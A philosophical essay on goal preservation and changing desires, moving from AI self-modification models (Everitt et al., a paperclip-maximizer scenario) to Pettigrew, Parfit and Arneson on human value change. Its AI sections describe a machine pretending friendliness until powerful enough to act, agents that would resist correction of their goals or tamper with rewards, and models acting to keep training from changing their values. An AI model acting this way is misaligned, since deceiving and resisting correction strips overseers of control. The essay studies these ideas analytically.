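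In an online discussion of the timing problem, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. Southan and his colleagues would say she doesn't have to press it. She paints on the first day, and on the second she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be.

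The critic seems to be right. Marian wants a blue wall, which is different from wanting to succeed at whatever goals she has. If she only wanted to avoid failing at her own goals, dropping one would be as good as achieving it. Another reader thought Southan was imagining a goal that isn't a desire. Southan replied to his critics that an AI might pursue an end for its own sake without caring about it in the way Gandhi cares about murder. That may be possible, but if wanting something is a disposition to bring it about, the agent will often be disposed to keep the desire too.

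### A pill that only removes distress

Suppose another pill would stop Gandhi from feeling distressed when he heard about a murder, but leave him as opposed to murder as ever. He can judge it as he judged the first pill, by asking what will happen if he takes it. He would still try to prevent murders, so there is no reason to expect more of them, and he would sleep better. The goal-preservation argument gives him no reason to refuse this pill, and if he prefers to sleep well, his present utility function favors taking it.

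This assumes that Gandhi's distress doesn't help him prevent murders. The commenter who felt a flash of anger at the tyrant thought that without it he would never ask how to help. If Gandhi is like that, he may have to refuse the pill. Suppose he prevents two murders a year with the distress and only one without it. If he took the pill, one more person would be murdered each year. But if being calm made him a better negotiator, he might prevent three, and he should take the pill even if he didn't mind the distress. In both cases the pill leaves his utility function unchanged, and his choice depends on how his emotions affect what he does.

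Gandhi might also believe that a good person is distressed by murder, and want to be such a person for its own sake. Taking the pill would then frustrate that desire without changing it, so he could consistently refuse. But most people who want to be less anxious or angry don't value their anxiety or anger in this way.

The pill might also have side effects, just as antidepressants leave some people caring less about their jobs. If Gandhi thought there was a real chance that it would weaken his opposition to murder, he would have to weigh that risk against the benefit to his sleep.

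### Three agents at a chessboard

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the goal-preservation argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases in which the argument fails. At each time step in the model, the agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. It then observes something. A utility function gives each step a number from 0 to 1, depending on what has happened so far.

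The agent cares less about later steps. A discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. The agent multiplies the utility of the next step by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on, and adds everything up:

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

If every step has the same utility c, this sum is c / (1 − γ). When the discount factor γ is 0.9, the sum is 10c.

Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which depends on whether its move was legal and on who has won. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command will change the agent's utility function so that it assigns 1 to every step, whatever happens on the board.

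Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees how the command will affect its play. Suppose honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the change, every move would be equally good, so the agent would have no reason to play well. Suppose its careless play would then earn only 0.1 per step by the original utility function.

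| Agent | Judges later steps by | Expects to play, after the change | Value of honest play | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either way, it makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | As well as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Carelessly | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function, because 10 is more than 6. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might type the command by accident or for no reason. The realistic agent does not make the change, because it still judges the future by its reward at chess and predicts that it would play badly after the change.

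Everitt and his colleagues proved a general theorem about each kind of agent. In Theorem 14, they showed that no policy is worth more to a hedonistic agent than always setting its utility function to 1. (A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation.) No step can score more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1 / (1 − γ), and always setting the utility function to 1 is worth exactly that much.

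According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent at a particular step. It might therefore damage itself badly while following a policy it considers optimal.

According to Theorem 16, if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later gives itself will also choose the best actions by that function. Suppose the agent considers a policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so adopting this policy has a lower expected value than keeping one that always chooses the best action. Since the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value, it doesn't adopt the worse policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

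A realistic agent can still make harmless changes. The chess agent could rewrite its program to run faster, or adopt a policy that would play badly only in positions it will never reach. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent might tamper with the chess program to get a high reward without winning, which would change what it observes rather than what it wants. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro suggests avoiding this problem by basing a chess machine's utility function on actual games of chess rather than the number in the register where it counts its wins.

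The hedonistic agent's reasoning also looks odd in ordinary decision theory. It compares a 10 from one utility function with a 6 from another, although the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. A function that gives every outcome a 1 represents the same preferences as one that gives every outcome a 0, since both represent indifference between all outcomes. The agent would be choosing to have no preferences because its new function would assign a high number to every outcome. Engineers could build a machine that worked like this, but the high number wouldn't be evidence that the change was in any sense good for the machine.

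A person who considers only how satisfied she will be afterwards reasons like the hedonistic agent. She could persuade herself to take Gandhi's pill if it would make her content enough with the murders.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard (2012) had already proved that a similar agent wouldn't modify itself. But he assumed that it would do so only for a strict improvement, since any other change would be wasted effort. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties between changing and staying the same however it likes, and still find that it makes only harmless changes. This improves on Hibbard's result, which doesn't rule out that the agent could just as rationally have ruined itself. The ignorant agent also has a best policy on which it never modifies itself, but it has equally good policies on which it does.

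### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 assumes modification independence, which has two conditions. First, the utility of what happens can't depend on the agent's modifications, so the chess agent cares about its reward but not about which utility function it has. Second, modifications can affect what the agent observes only through its actions. For example, its opponent can't inspect its utility function and refuse to play because of what the agent wants.

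The assumption makes the theorem more useful to designers, because they can prevent bad modifications without punishing the agent for modifying itself. But it isn't true of people. People react to what others want, and many care about what they themselves want. Either can give an agent a good reason to change its utility function, even if it judges the change by its current one.

Suppose a tyrant threatens to kill a thousand people unless Gandhi takes the murder pill. Gandhi expects the police would stop him after he had killed ten. If he believes the threat and cares only about how many people are murdered, he should take the pill. He is still a realistic agent, since he foresees what he will do and judges it by his present standards. A bribe could also give him a reason to take the pill.

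In a comment on erratio's post, a reader describes two agents who could gain by swapping goals. Alex is good at painting but cares only about good music, while Beth is good at composing but cares only about good paintings. If they swap goals, Beth will write music, which is what Alex wants now, and Alex will paint, which is what Beth wants now. If they trusted each other or a court could enforce a contract, they could agree to work for each other and wouldn't need to swap. Swapping goals is useful here because it ensures that each will do the work the other wants.

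### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions often make promises and threats reliable. In one example, Jones wants to steal Smith's $200 briefcase. If he does, Smith can go to court to get it back, but would lose $300 in earnings by doing so. A Smith who cared only about money would not go to court, and Jones, knowing this, would steal the briefcase. But if Jones knows that Smith would be angry enough to go to court whatever it cost, he will not steal it. Smith's disposition to get angry saves him $200, even though acting on the anger would cost him more than the briefcase is worth.

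When Smith is angry, he prefers punishing Jones to keeping his $300. Before the theft he may care only about money, but he would still have good reason to choose to be someone whose preferences change this way, as long as other people could tell. Omohundro mentions a similar exception for machines, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. An AI could add a desire for retribution to its utility function and deter rivals from harming it by showing them the change.

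On LessWrong, one reader who rarely got angry and tended to put up with bad treatment worried about losing this kind of protection. The reader wanted to keep enough outrage to stop people from taking advantage. Another answered that you can yell at someone without being outraged. That is true when yelling is worth the trouble, but Frank's point is about cases where it isn't and a calm person would sensibly back down.

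Smith's anger protects him only if Jones can recognize it beforehand. If anger were easy to fake, Smith would do better to look vengeful and stay calm, and soon nobody would believe a threatening look. Frank thought that blushing, facial expressions and reputation are hard enough to fake that others can often judge what someone is like. But anger is a crude deterrent. It doesn't stop a thief who has never met Smith, and two people with the same disposition may start a feud that harms them both far more than losing a briefcase would. So someone who wants to get rid of her rage has to consider what it deters, which might be very little.

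### Could a machine give up its final goal?

James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström used a similar idea to argue that an advanced AI might change its final goal. They imagine a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and depends, for now, on people who could switch it off. It would do best to keep its goal and pretend to be friendly until it was powerful enough to do as it liked, but it calculates that people would probably catch it. So it actually changes its utility function, and when its programmers remain suspicious, it rewrites its code so that they can read its goals more easily.

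Some invented numbers show why this could be rational. Suppose that if the machine only pretends to put human welfare first, it has a 1 percent chance of getting away with it and making 50 million paperclips. Otherwise, people switch it off and it makes none, so pretending produces 500,000 paperclips on average. If it truly comes to put human welfare first, and keeps a minor interest in paperclips, people will let it run a factory that makes a million. By its original standard, the change is twice as good as pretending.

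Later the machine starts to worry that someone might blackmail it by threatening to destroy a great many paperclips. So it gives itself a huge dislike of giving in to blackmail, and makes sure that potential blackmailers know. Eventually it becomes far more intelligent than people and could turn them all into paperclips. Under its original utility function it would have wanted to, but it has since changed that function and no longer does.

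The story is consistent with the goal-preservation argument's premise that agents judge their options by their present utility functions, but it conflicts with the claim that a different utility function will usually bring about worse results. How often it will depends on how well others can tell what an agent wants. If nobody can tell what a machine wants, it gains nothing by changing its goals, because pretending to change them would get it the same treatment. A machine that nobody can threaten or switch off would also have little to gain. The case for changing goals is most plausible for an agent that other people can both understand and stop, and it would be rash to assume that advanced AI systems will be like that.

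### Wanting to want something

Bostrom notes that an agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. Suppose Nora wants, for its own sake, to care about her flatmate. A pill that made her care would satisfy that desire, but it would also change her utility function, since she would give up things for her flatmate that she would previously have kept. She has to weigh the two effects, and she may decide against taking the pill if it would lead her to spend every weekend on her flatmate's problems.

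Many of the changes people want to make to themselves wouldn't change their utility functions. An addict who has decided to give up heroin may be glad to lose his craving for it, because the craving keeps him from doing what he prefers. If he already ranks life without heroin above life with it, losing the craving doesn't change that ranking, so he isn't an exception to the argument that a rational agent would preserve its goals. He is an exception only if he values heroin for its own sake and wants to stop valuing it.

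Omohundro gives a more artificial example, in which a machine's utility is how long the utility function stored inside it equals zero. The machine can gain utility only by replacing its stored function with one that equals zero. He also mentions that a large utility function takes up memory, so a machine might delete parts it never expects to use. Neither case is very relevant to humans.

According to Bostrom, people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who thinks she wants to be a doctor may find in her first year of training that she never did. If she had protected her goal against every change, she would have preserved a mistake about what she wanted. This shows only that she should be open to learning what she wants, not that she should take a pill that would make her want something else.

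### Do existing AI systems have utility functions to keep?

An agent can't preserve a utility function that it doesn't have. Omohundro expects advanced machines to acquire one, because agents without one, such as those with circular preferences, can waste their resources. A machine that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such a cycle, but the goal-preservation argument doesn't show which change it should make. The musician with circular preferences between three orchestras could become consistent by putting any one of them first, but for each one, there is another she currently prefers.

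In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether large language models have consistent preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an endangered species, and then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of them. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

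These results are surprisingly orderly for systems that learned mainly by predicting text. But the researchers made the models choose, so a model with no preference between two outcomes had to express one anyway. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised this problem the same year. Mazeika's group had reported that the model GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others, but when Khan and her colleagues let it answer that it was neutral, it mostly did. They also found that small changes in how they asked a question could change models' answers considerably.

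Even perfectly consistent answers might not reveal a model's goals. The model could be estimating how good most people would think each outcome is, without being disposed to bring any of them about. The finding about open-ended questions is some evidence against this, but the models only gave answers and didn't have to work towards anything over time.

Goal preservation also requires preferences that last, not just preferences that are consistent at one moment. Strengthening a single emotion vector changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences. If a model's preferences can change that easily within a conversation, it isn't clear which ones it would protect. In some experiments, models have acted to keep training from changing their values, which fits the goal-preservation argument but doesn't show that they have a complete utility function.

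A more basic difference is that most existing systems, unlike the agents in Everitt's model, don't choose at each step what they will want at the next. Developers decide how to train them and judge the results by what the developers themselves want. A realistic agent in the model would try to prevent such training if it could, even when its utility function was a mistake. Everitt and colleagues count this as a drawback of realistic agents, since designers who gave an agent the wrong goals would want to be able to correct them.

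## How should people choose when their desires will change?

Most people have much less control over what they will want later than Gandhi, who can keep his opposition to murder by refusing a pill. Their desires change as they grow older, fall ill or move to another country, and often because of choices they make for other reasons. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, cites research finding that training as a police officer makes people value conformity more. A recruit who wanted to prevent this would have to find another job, which would probably change her values too.

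Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. She would rather not, mainly because she would see less of her friends. But several of them have become parents and now prefer an evening with the baby to an evening out, though they like their friends as much as ever. She expects the same would happen to her. She will stay childless if she goes by her present utilities, as the realistic agent at the chessboard did, but she will have the child if she goes by the utilities she would have as a mother.

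She can't decide by asking which choice she would be glad of later, because she might be glad of either. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, describes the opposite predicament, in which a man will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Bykvist thinks the man's feelings about the life he doesn't lead are irrelevant. Suppose that as a husband he would give marriage a 5 and single life a 7, and that as a bachelor he would give marriage an 8 and single life a 4. The 7 and the 8 are ratings of the life he isn't leading, so we leave them out. If the other two ratings can be compared, marriage comes out ahead by 5 to 4, although he will wish he hadn't married.

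### The Russian nobleman

Some people try to stop their later selves from acting on changed desires. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Suppose he later loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

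Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thought the older man could not release his wife, because in an important sense he is not the man she made the promise to. *Parfit and the Russians* presents this as one of several ways Parfit's view of persons would change our moral concepts.

Why the husband changed his mind also seems to matter. If he has learned that the transfer would leave the peasants worse off, his younger self would presumably have wanted to know, and it would be foolish of his wife to refuse. Treating the two men as different people is also awkward, because the older man inherits the land. If he were someone else, the younger man would have given away another man's land. Parfit's view works better if the difference is a matter of degree, so that the older man is still the same person but less closely connected to his younger self.

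Dementia raises the same problem in real life. A lifelong vegetarian may sign a document asking her carers never to give her meat, and later, with advanced dementia, ask for some. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, doubts that a person's earlier wishes should automatically override her later ones. Dementia can make someone worse at predicting the results of her choices, so she may need help to get what she wants. But he sees less reason to think that the disease makes her desires less legitimate. This distinction is hard to apply if the vegetarian has forgotten where meat comes from, because we don't know whether she would still want it if she remembered.

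### Experiences nobody can judge in advance

Nora may not know how much she would value being a mother. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences teach people things they cannot learn any other way. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of color, but she learns what seeing red is like only when she leaves. Paul thinks becoming a parent is like this for many people.

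Such an experience need not change anyone's values. A person who eats durian, a fruit that some people love and others hate, learns what it tastes like but may otherwise stay the same. Conversely, a police recruit may know fairly well how the job will change her. Becoming a parent often gives people an experience they couldn't have imagined and also changes their values. Paul thought that people who can't know what parenthood would be like can't give it a utility, so they can't choose it by calculating expected utility. She suggested that they ask instead whether they want to discover what it is like. As Pettigrew points out, prospective parents care about other things too, and it is unclear why they should ignore them.

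He would treat Nora's ignorance of her own utilities like ignorance of the weather. Suppose staying childless is worth 0 to her, and that 10 percent of parents value parenthood at 10, 60 percent at 3 and 30 percent at −12. If she has no idea which group she would join, the expected utility of having a child is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8. She should stay childless even though 70 percent of parents are glad they had children, because the other 30 percent dislike parenthood so much.

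Paul objects that choosing this way would alienate a person from her own decision, since she would be relying on statistics about other people. Pettigrew answers that she uses the statistics as evidence about herself, unlike someone who adopts the majority's moral opinions because he can't make up his own mind. This seems right, but the statistics have another limitation. A mother who values parenthood at 10 is using the utilities that motherhood gave her. Even if Nora were certain she would become one of these mothers, she would still have to decide how much those utilities should count now.

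### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew wrote his book after years of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, which in the end he didn't do. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as its head. The head may favor her own projects to some extent, but she decides for everyone. He sees a person as a collection of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. To evaluate a possible life, Pettigrew multiplies the utility each self gives it by that self's weight and adds up the results. The weights add up to 1.

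Suppose having a child is worth 4 to Nora now and 9 to the mother she would become. Staying childless is worth 6 to her now and would still be worth 6 to her later. If her future self has a weight of w and her present self has the rest, the two options score:

Parenthood: 4 × (1 − w) + 9 × w = 4 + 5w

Childlessness: 6 × (1 − w) + 6 × w = 6

Parenthood scores higher only if 4 + 5w is more than 6, so w, the future self's weight, must be more than 0.4. With equal weights, parenthood scores 6.5 against 6. If the future self's weight is only 0.3, it scores 5.5 against 6. The realistic agent gives the future self's utilities no weight, and the hedonistic agent gives them all the weight.

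The philosopher Sarah Moss questioned whether Pettigrew's sum is needed, since Nora's present utilities may already reflect how much she cares about what she will value later. If the 4 includes this concern, adding the 9 counts it twice. Pettigrew replies that the 4 should reflect only what she now values about the life itself, and that the weighted sum gives the utilities she should use to decide. This reply works only on the mental reading of utility, and he agrees that the objection succeeds on the behavioral one.

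The answer can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura gives the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and Noni does the reverse. Each is 75 percent sure that the film is the one she likes, so each expects a utility of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 and would rather go than stay at home, which is worth 0. But whichever film it is, the average of their utilities is −1, so they should stay at home. A person's selves can disagree in this way too. "Having a child" covers very different children, and Nora might come to value the kind she expects to have. Pettigrew's solution is to describe the outcomes in enough detail that none of her selves would care about any more. This rule seems right,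 but no real person could follow it exactly.

### Is the mother's 9 really more than 6?

The sum assumes that Nora and the mother measure utility on the same scale. The utility theorem doesn't provide a shared scale, because each self's zero and unit are arbitrary. If we halve all the mother's utilities, they still describe her preferences, but her 9 becomes 4.5, and parenthood loses no matter how much weight she has. If we add 3 to them instead, her 9 becomes 12, and parenthood wins if her weight is more than 0.25.

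When a fixed group of people add up their utilities, only the units matter, since raising one member's utilities by 3 adds 3 to every option's total. But the mother Nora would become exists only if Nora has a child. Raising the mother's utilities therefore raises the total for parenthood but not for childlessness, so Pettigrew has to set the zero point as well as the units.

One method, from the economist John Harsanyi, would have Nora imagine being her present self in one situation and the mother in another, and say which she would prefer. If Paul is right, she can't imagine being the mother well enough to do this. Another method sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. But then someone could raise the utility of a lemon ice cream just by thinking of a worse form of torture, because everything else would now be further from the bottom of the scale.

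Pettigrew's own method relies on comparing differences. Once Nora is a mother, she might judge that the value she places on parenthood has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between living near her friends and living alone in a strange town. If that gap was 5 on her old scale, the value of parenthood has risen from 4 to 9. Together with a similar comparison for an outcome she values more or less than parenthood, this would fix both the zero and the unit of her new scale.

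Comparing present and future utilities makes sense only if desires have strengths of their own, beyond being stronger or weaker than the same person's other desires. Pettigrew thinks they do. A stronger desire leads someone to take greater risks, hope more keenly and feel more disappointed if she fails. The risks Nora takes aren't enough to show whether she wants something more as a mother than she did before, because they only reflect how she compares her options at the time. Hope and disappointment might help, so a person may need emotion to compare her present utilities with her future ones, even if she doesn't need it to have a utility function. But emotions are a rough guide, because Nora may become more easily disappointed as she gets older. She also has to decide before she can make the comparison as a mother, so the 9 is at best an educated guess.

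### How much should each self count?

Nora's decision also depends on which selves she includes. If she gives equal weight to a past self who would also have valued parenthood at 4, parenthood scores (4 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 5.7, and loses. If she counts each of the next 40 years as a separate self, her future selves as a mother far outnumber her present self, and parenthood wins easily.

Past desires often seem not to count. Heathwood describes a problem that led Richard Brandt to give up the view that people benefit from getting what they want. A man has always wanted to hear rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but a week before it his tastes change and he wants easy listening instead. It would be silly to play rock and roll out of respect for what he wanted for 49 years. Yet many people think the nobleman's wife should respect his youthful ideals. The best explanation is probably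 that the man wanted rock and roll only on the assumption that he would still like it, while the young nobleman wanted the peasants to have the land whether or not he went on wanting it. Parfit called desires like the man's conditional on their own persistence.

Pettigrew thinks a past self sometimes deserves weight because it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. He also suggests giving more weight to selves whose relevant values are close to one's present values. In his example, Fernando can commit now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that once he retires he will want to leave the money to his children. With fixed weights, Fernando would have to follow his future self's wishes if that self wanted the money badly enough. If the weight falls as the two selves' values move apart, a future self with more extreme values doesn't automatically decide the choice.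 Nora could apply the same rule to the mother, whose evenings she wouldn't want, but the rule doesn't determine whether the mother's weight should be 0.3 or 0.5, and Nora's decision depends on that.

### Desires about desires

Someone who doesn't know which utilities to use might ask which she would like to have. In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt described an addict who both wants a drug and wants not to take it, and who wants to act on the second desire. If the addict takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt thought, he is moved by a force other than his own will, because he has sided with the desire not to take it. Another addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has the same two desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

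On this approach, Nora should have a child if she wishes she were someone who preferred having one. But her wishes about her desires may change too. As a mother she may be glad to have a mother's desires, just as she is now glad to have her current ones. Pettigrew also sees no reason why a desire about desires should always have priority. Suppose a man enjoys reality television and wishes he preferred Handel. He could learn to prefer Handel, but he could just as consistently give up the wish. He may even wish he were content with his tastes, which is a desire about a desire about a desire.

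This objection seems correct, but Frankfurt's addict still has a good reason to change. He wants to lose his craving because it threatens his health, his marriage and much else that he values, and his wish gets its authority from those values. The man who wants to prefer Handel may have no similar reason.

The hardest cases are those in which the wish is intrinsic. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything and sees no value in frivolity, but would like to be a little more frivolous. He could become so by spending more time with his friend Gail. Pettigrew thinks it is right for Giang to follow this higher-order desire. The change Giang wants is modest and he would keep most of his current values, so his present self would lose little.

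### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes says that they are sour. Taken literally, his statement means he has changed a belief about the grapes. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about cases in which the desire itself goes away because the person can't have the thing. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive preferences, and they worry that a poor woman who says she is content may have stopped wanting an education only because nobody would ever have given her one.

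Elster distinguished this process, which people don't notice, from deliberately changing one's character, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. He thought that people who adapt without noticing tend to value what they can't have less, whereas people who plan the change tend to value what they can have more. A man turned down by several women might dwell on their faults, or he might deliberately learn to appreciate the woman who accepted him.

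Pettigrew defends some adaptive preferences on similar grounds. A lawyer who loved fine food and foreign cities may develop dementia and come to love coloring in pictures and dancing to a stereo. Although her friends may see this as a sad reduction of her desires, someone with few options can pay closer attention to each, and may find pleasures that she used to be too busy to notice.

Pettigrew doesn't extend this defense to people who adapt to oppression, although adapting can score higher in his sum. Suppose a woman's life in an unjust society is worth 2 to her past, present and future selves. By campaigning, she can raise it to 3 for all of them. Or she can train herself to approve of the injustice, so that her life stays at 2 for her past and present selves but is worth 8 to her future self. With equal weights, campaigning scores 3 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + 8) / 3 = 4. Pettigrew finds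 this result monstrous, and it is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves with very different values. Campaigning scores higher if the self who approves of the injustice gets less than one sixth of the total weight.

This solution gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For a woman who has already learned to approve of the injustice, the distant future self is the free and angry one, so under the same rule she would discount it. Pettigrew mentions that we might also give no weight to selves with impermissible values. That would help both women, but it requires a moral standard that doesn't come from anyone's utilities.

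### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined being married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that he would be better satisfied over his whole life if he took it. Suppose he is already happy, and that Sam would get a similar pill and not miss him.

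If a person's life goes better the more satisfied he is, taking the pill is better for Arneson. He would lose his marriage, but his new satisfactions would more than make up for it, and afterwards he wouldn't want to go back. Still, refusing the pill is not much like a young man's shortsighted refusal to save for his old age. The young man will grow old and need money whatever he does, but Arneson will want to hear sermons only if he takes the pill, so refusing it would leave no desire for sermons unsatisfied.

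His later approval doesn't count for much either. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar problem for governments that steer people's choices and justify this by saying that those people will approve. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that people may approve only because the choice changed their values. Arneson would approve of whichever he had taken last, the pill or an antidote. If he took the antidote and went back to Sam, he would think taking the pill had been a mistake.

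John Rawls objected that theories favoring the pill treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for more satisfaction. A defender can reply that there is nothing wrong with being such a person, and that Arneson should take the pill if he cares more about satisfaction than about Sam. But if he cares more about Sam, as most people in his position would, it is hard to see why he should act as though he didn't.

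Brian Barry answered Rawls by distinguishing two ways of valuing satisfied desires. We might want people to get what they want, or we might want there to be as many satisfied desires as possible, even if we have to create the desires first. Only the second view recommends the pill, and Parfit gives an example that makes this view hard to believe. Someone offers to addict you to a drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will have an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have a supply. If creating and satisfying desires made your life better, the addiction would benefit you.

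Some defenders of the view that people benefit from getting what they want give a different answer. The philosopher Xiang Yu suggests that people have hidden desires, which might include a desire not to have their attachments replaced. Taking the pill would frustrate that desire. But we can always imagine a stronger pill whose satisfactions outweigh the hidden desire as well.

But counting only the desires people already have seems too strict. Parents would have no reason to help a child develop a new interest, such as music, for the enjoyment it will bring. Defenders of the strict view can reply that the child was already disposed to enjoy music, or doesn't want to be bored. This reply is harder to make about Nora, because a mother's love for her particular child doesn't satisfy a desire she had all along. On the strict view, most of the 9 would count for nothing.

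Saying that the two sets of desires are too different to compare doesn't help either. Most people would be very sorry, for a friend's sake, if the friend swallowed the pill by accident, but Arneson noted that we should be neither glad nor sorry if the desires couldn't be compared.

A weighted sum lets new satisfactions count, but only partly. Suppose Arneson's present life is worth 8 to him both now and later, while the life after the pill is worth 1 to him now and 12 to the man he would become. He should take the pill only if that man's weight is more than 7/11, or about 0.64. If a stronger pill raised the 12 to 50, a weight of just over one seventh would be enough. So Arneson can refuse every such pill only if the weight falls as his future self grows less like him. One reason for it to fall is that a man who no longer cares about Sam, his friends or philosophy shares so little with Arneson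 that his satisfaction hardly benefits Arneson. Nora would still love her friends if she had a child, so she can give much more weight to the mother she would become.
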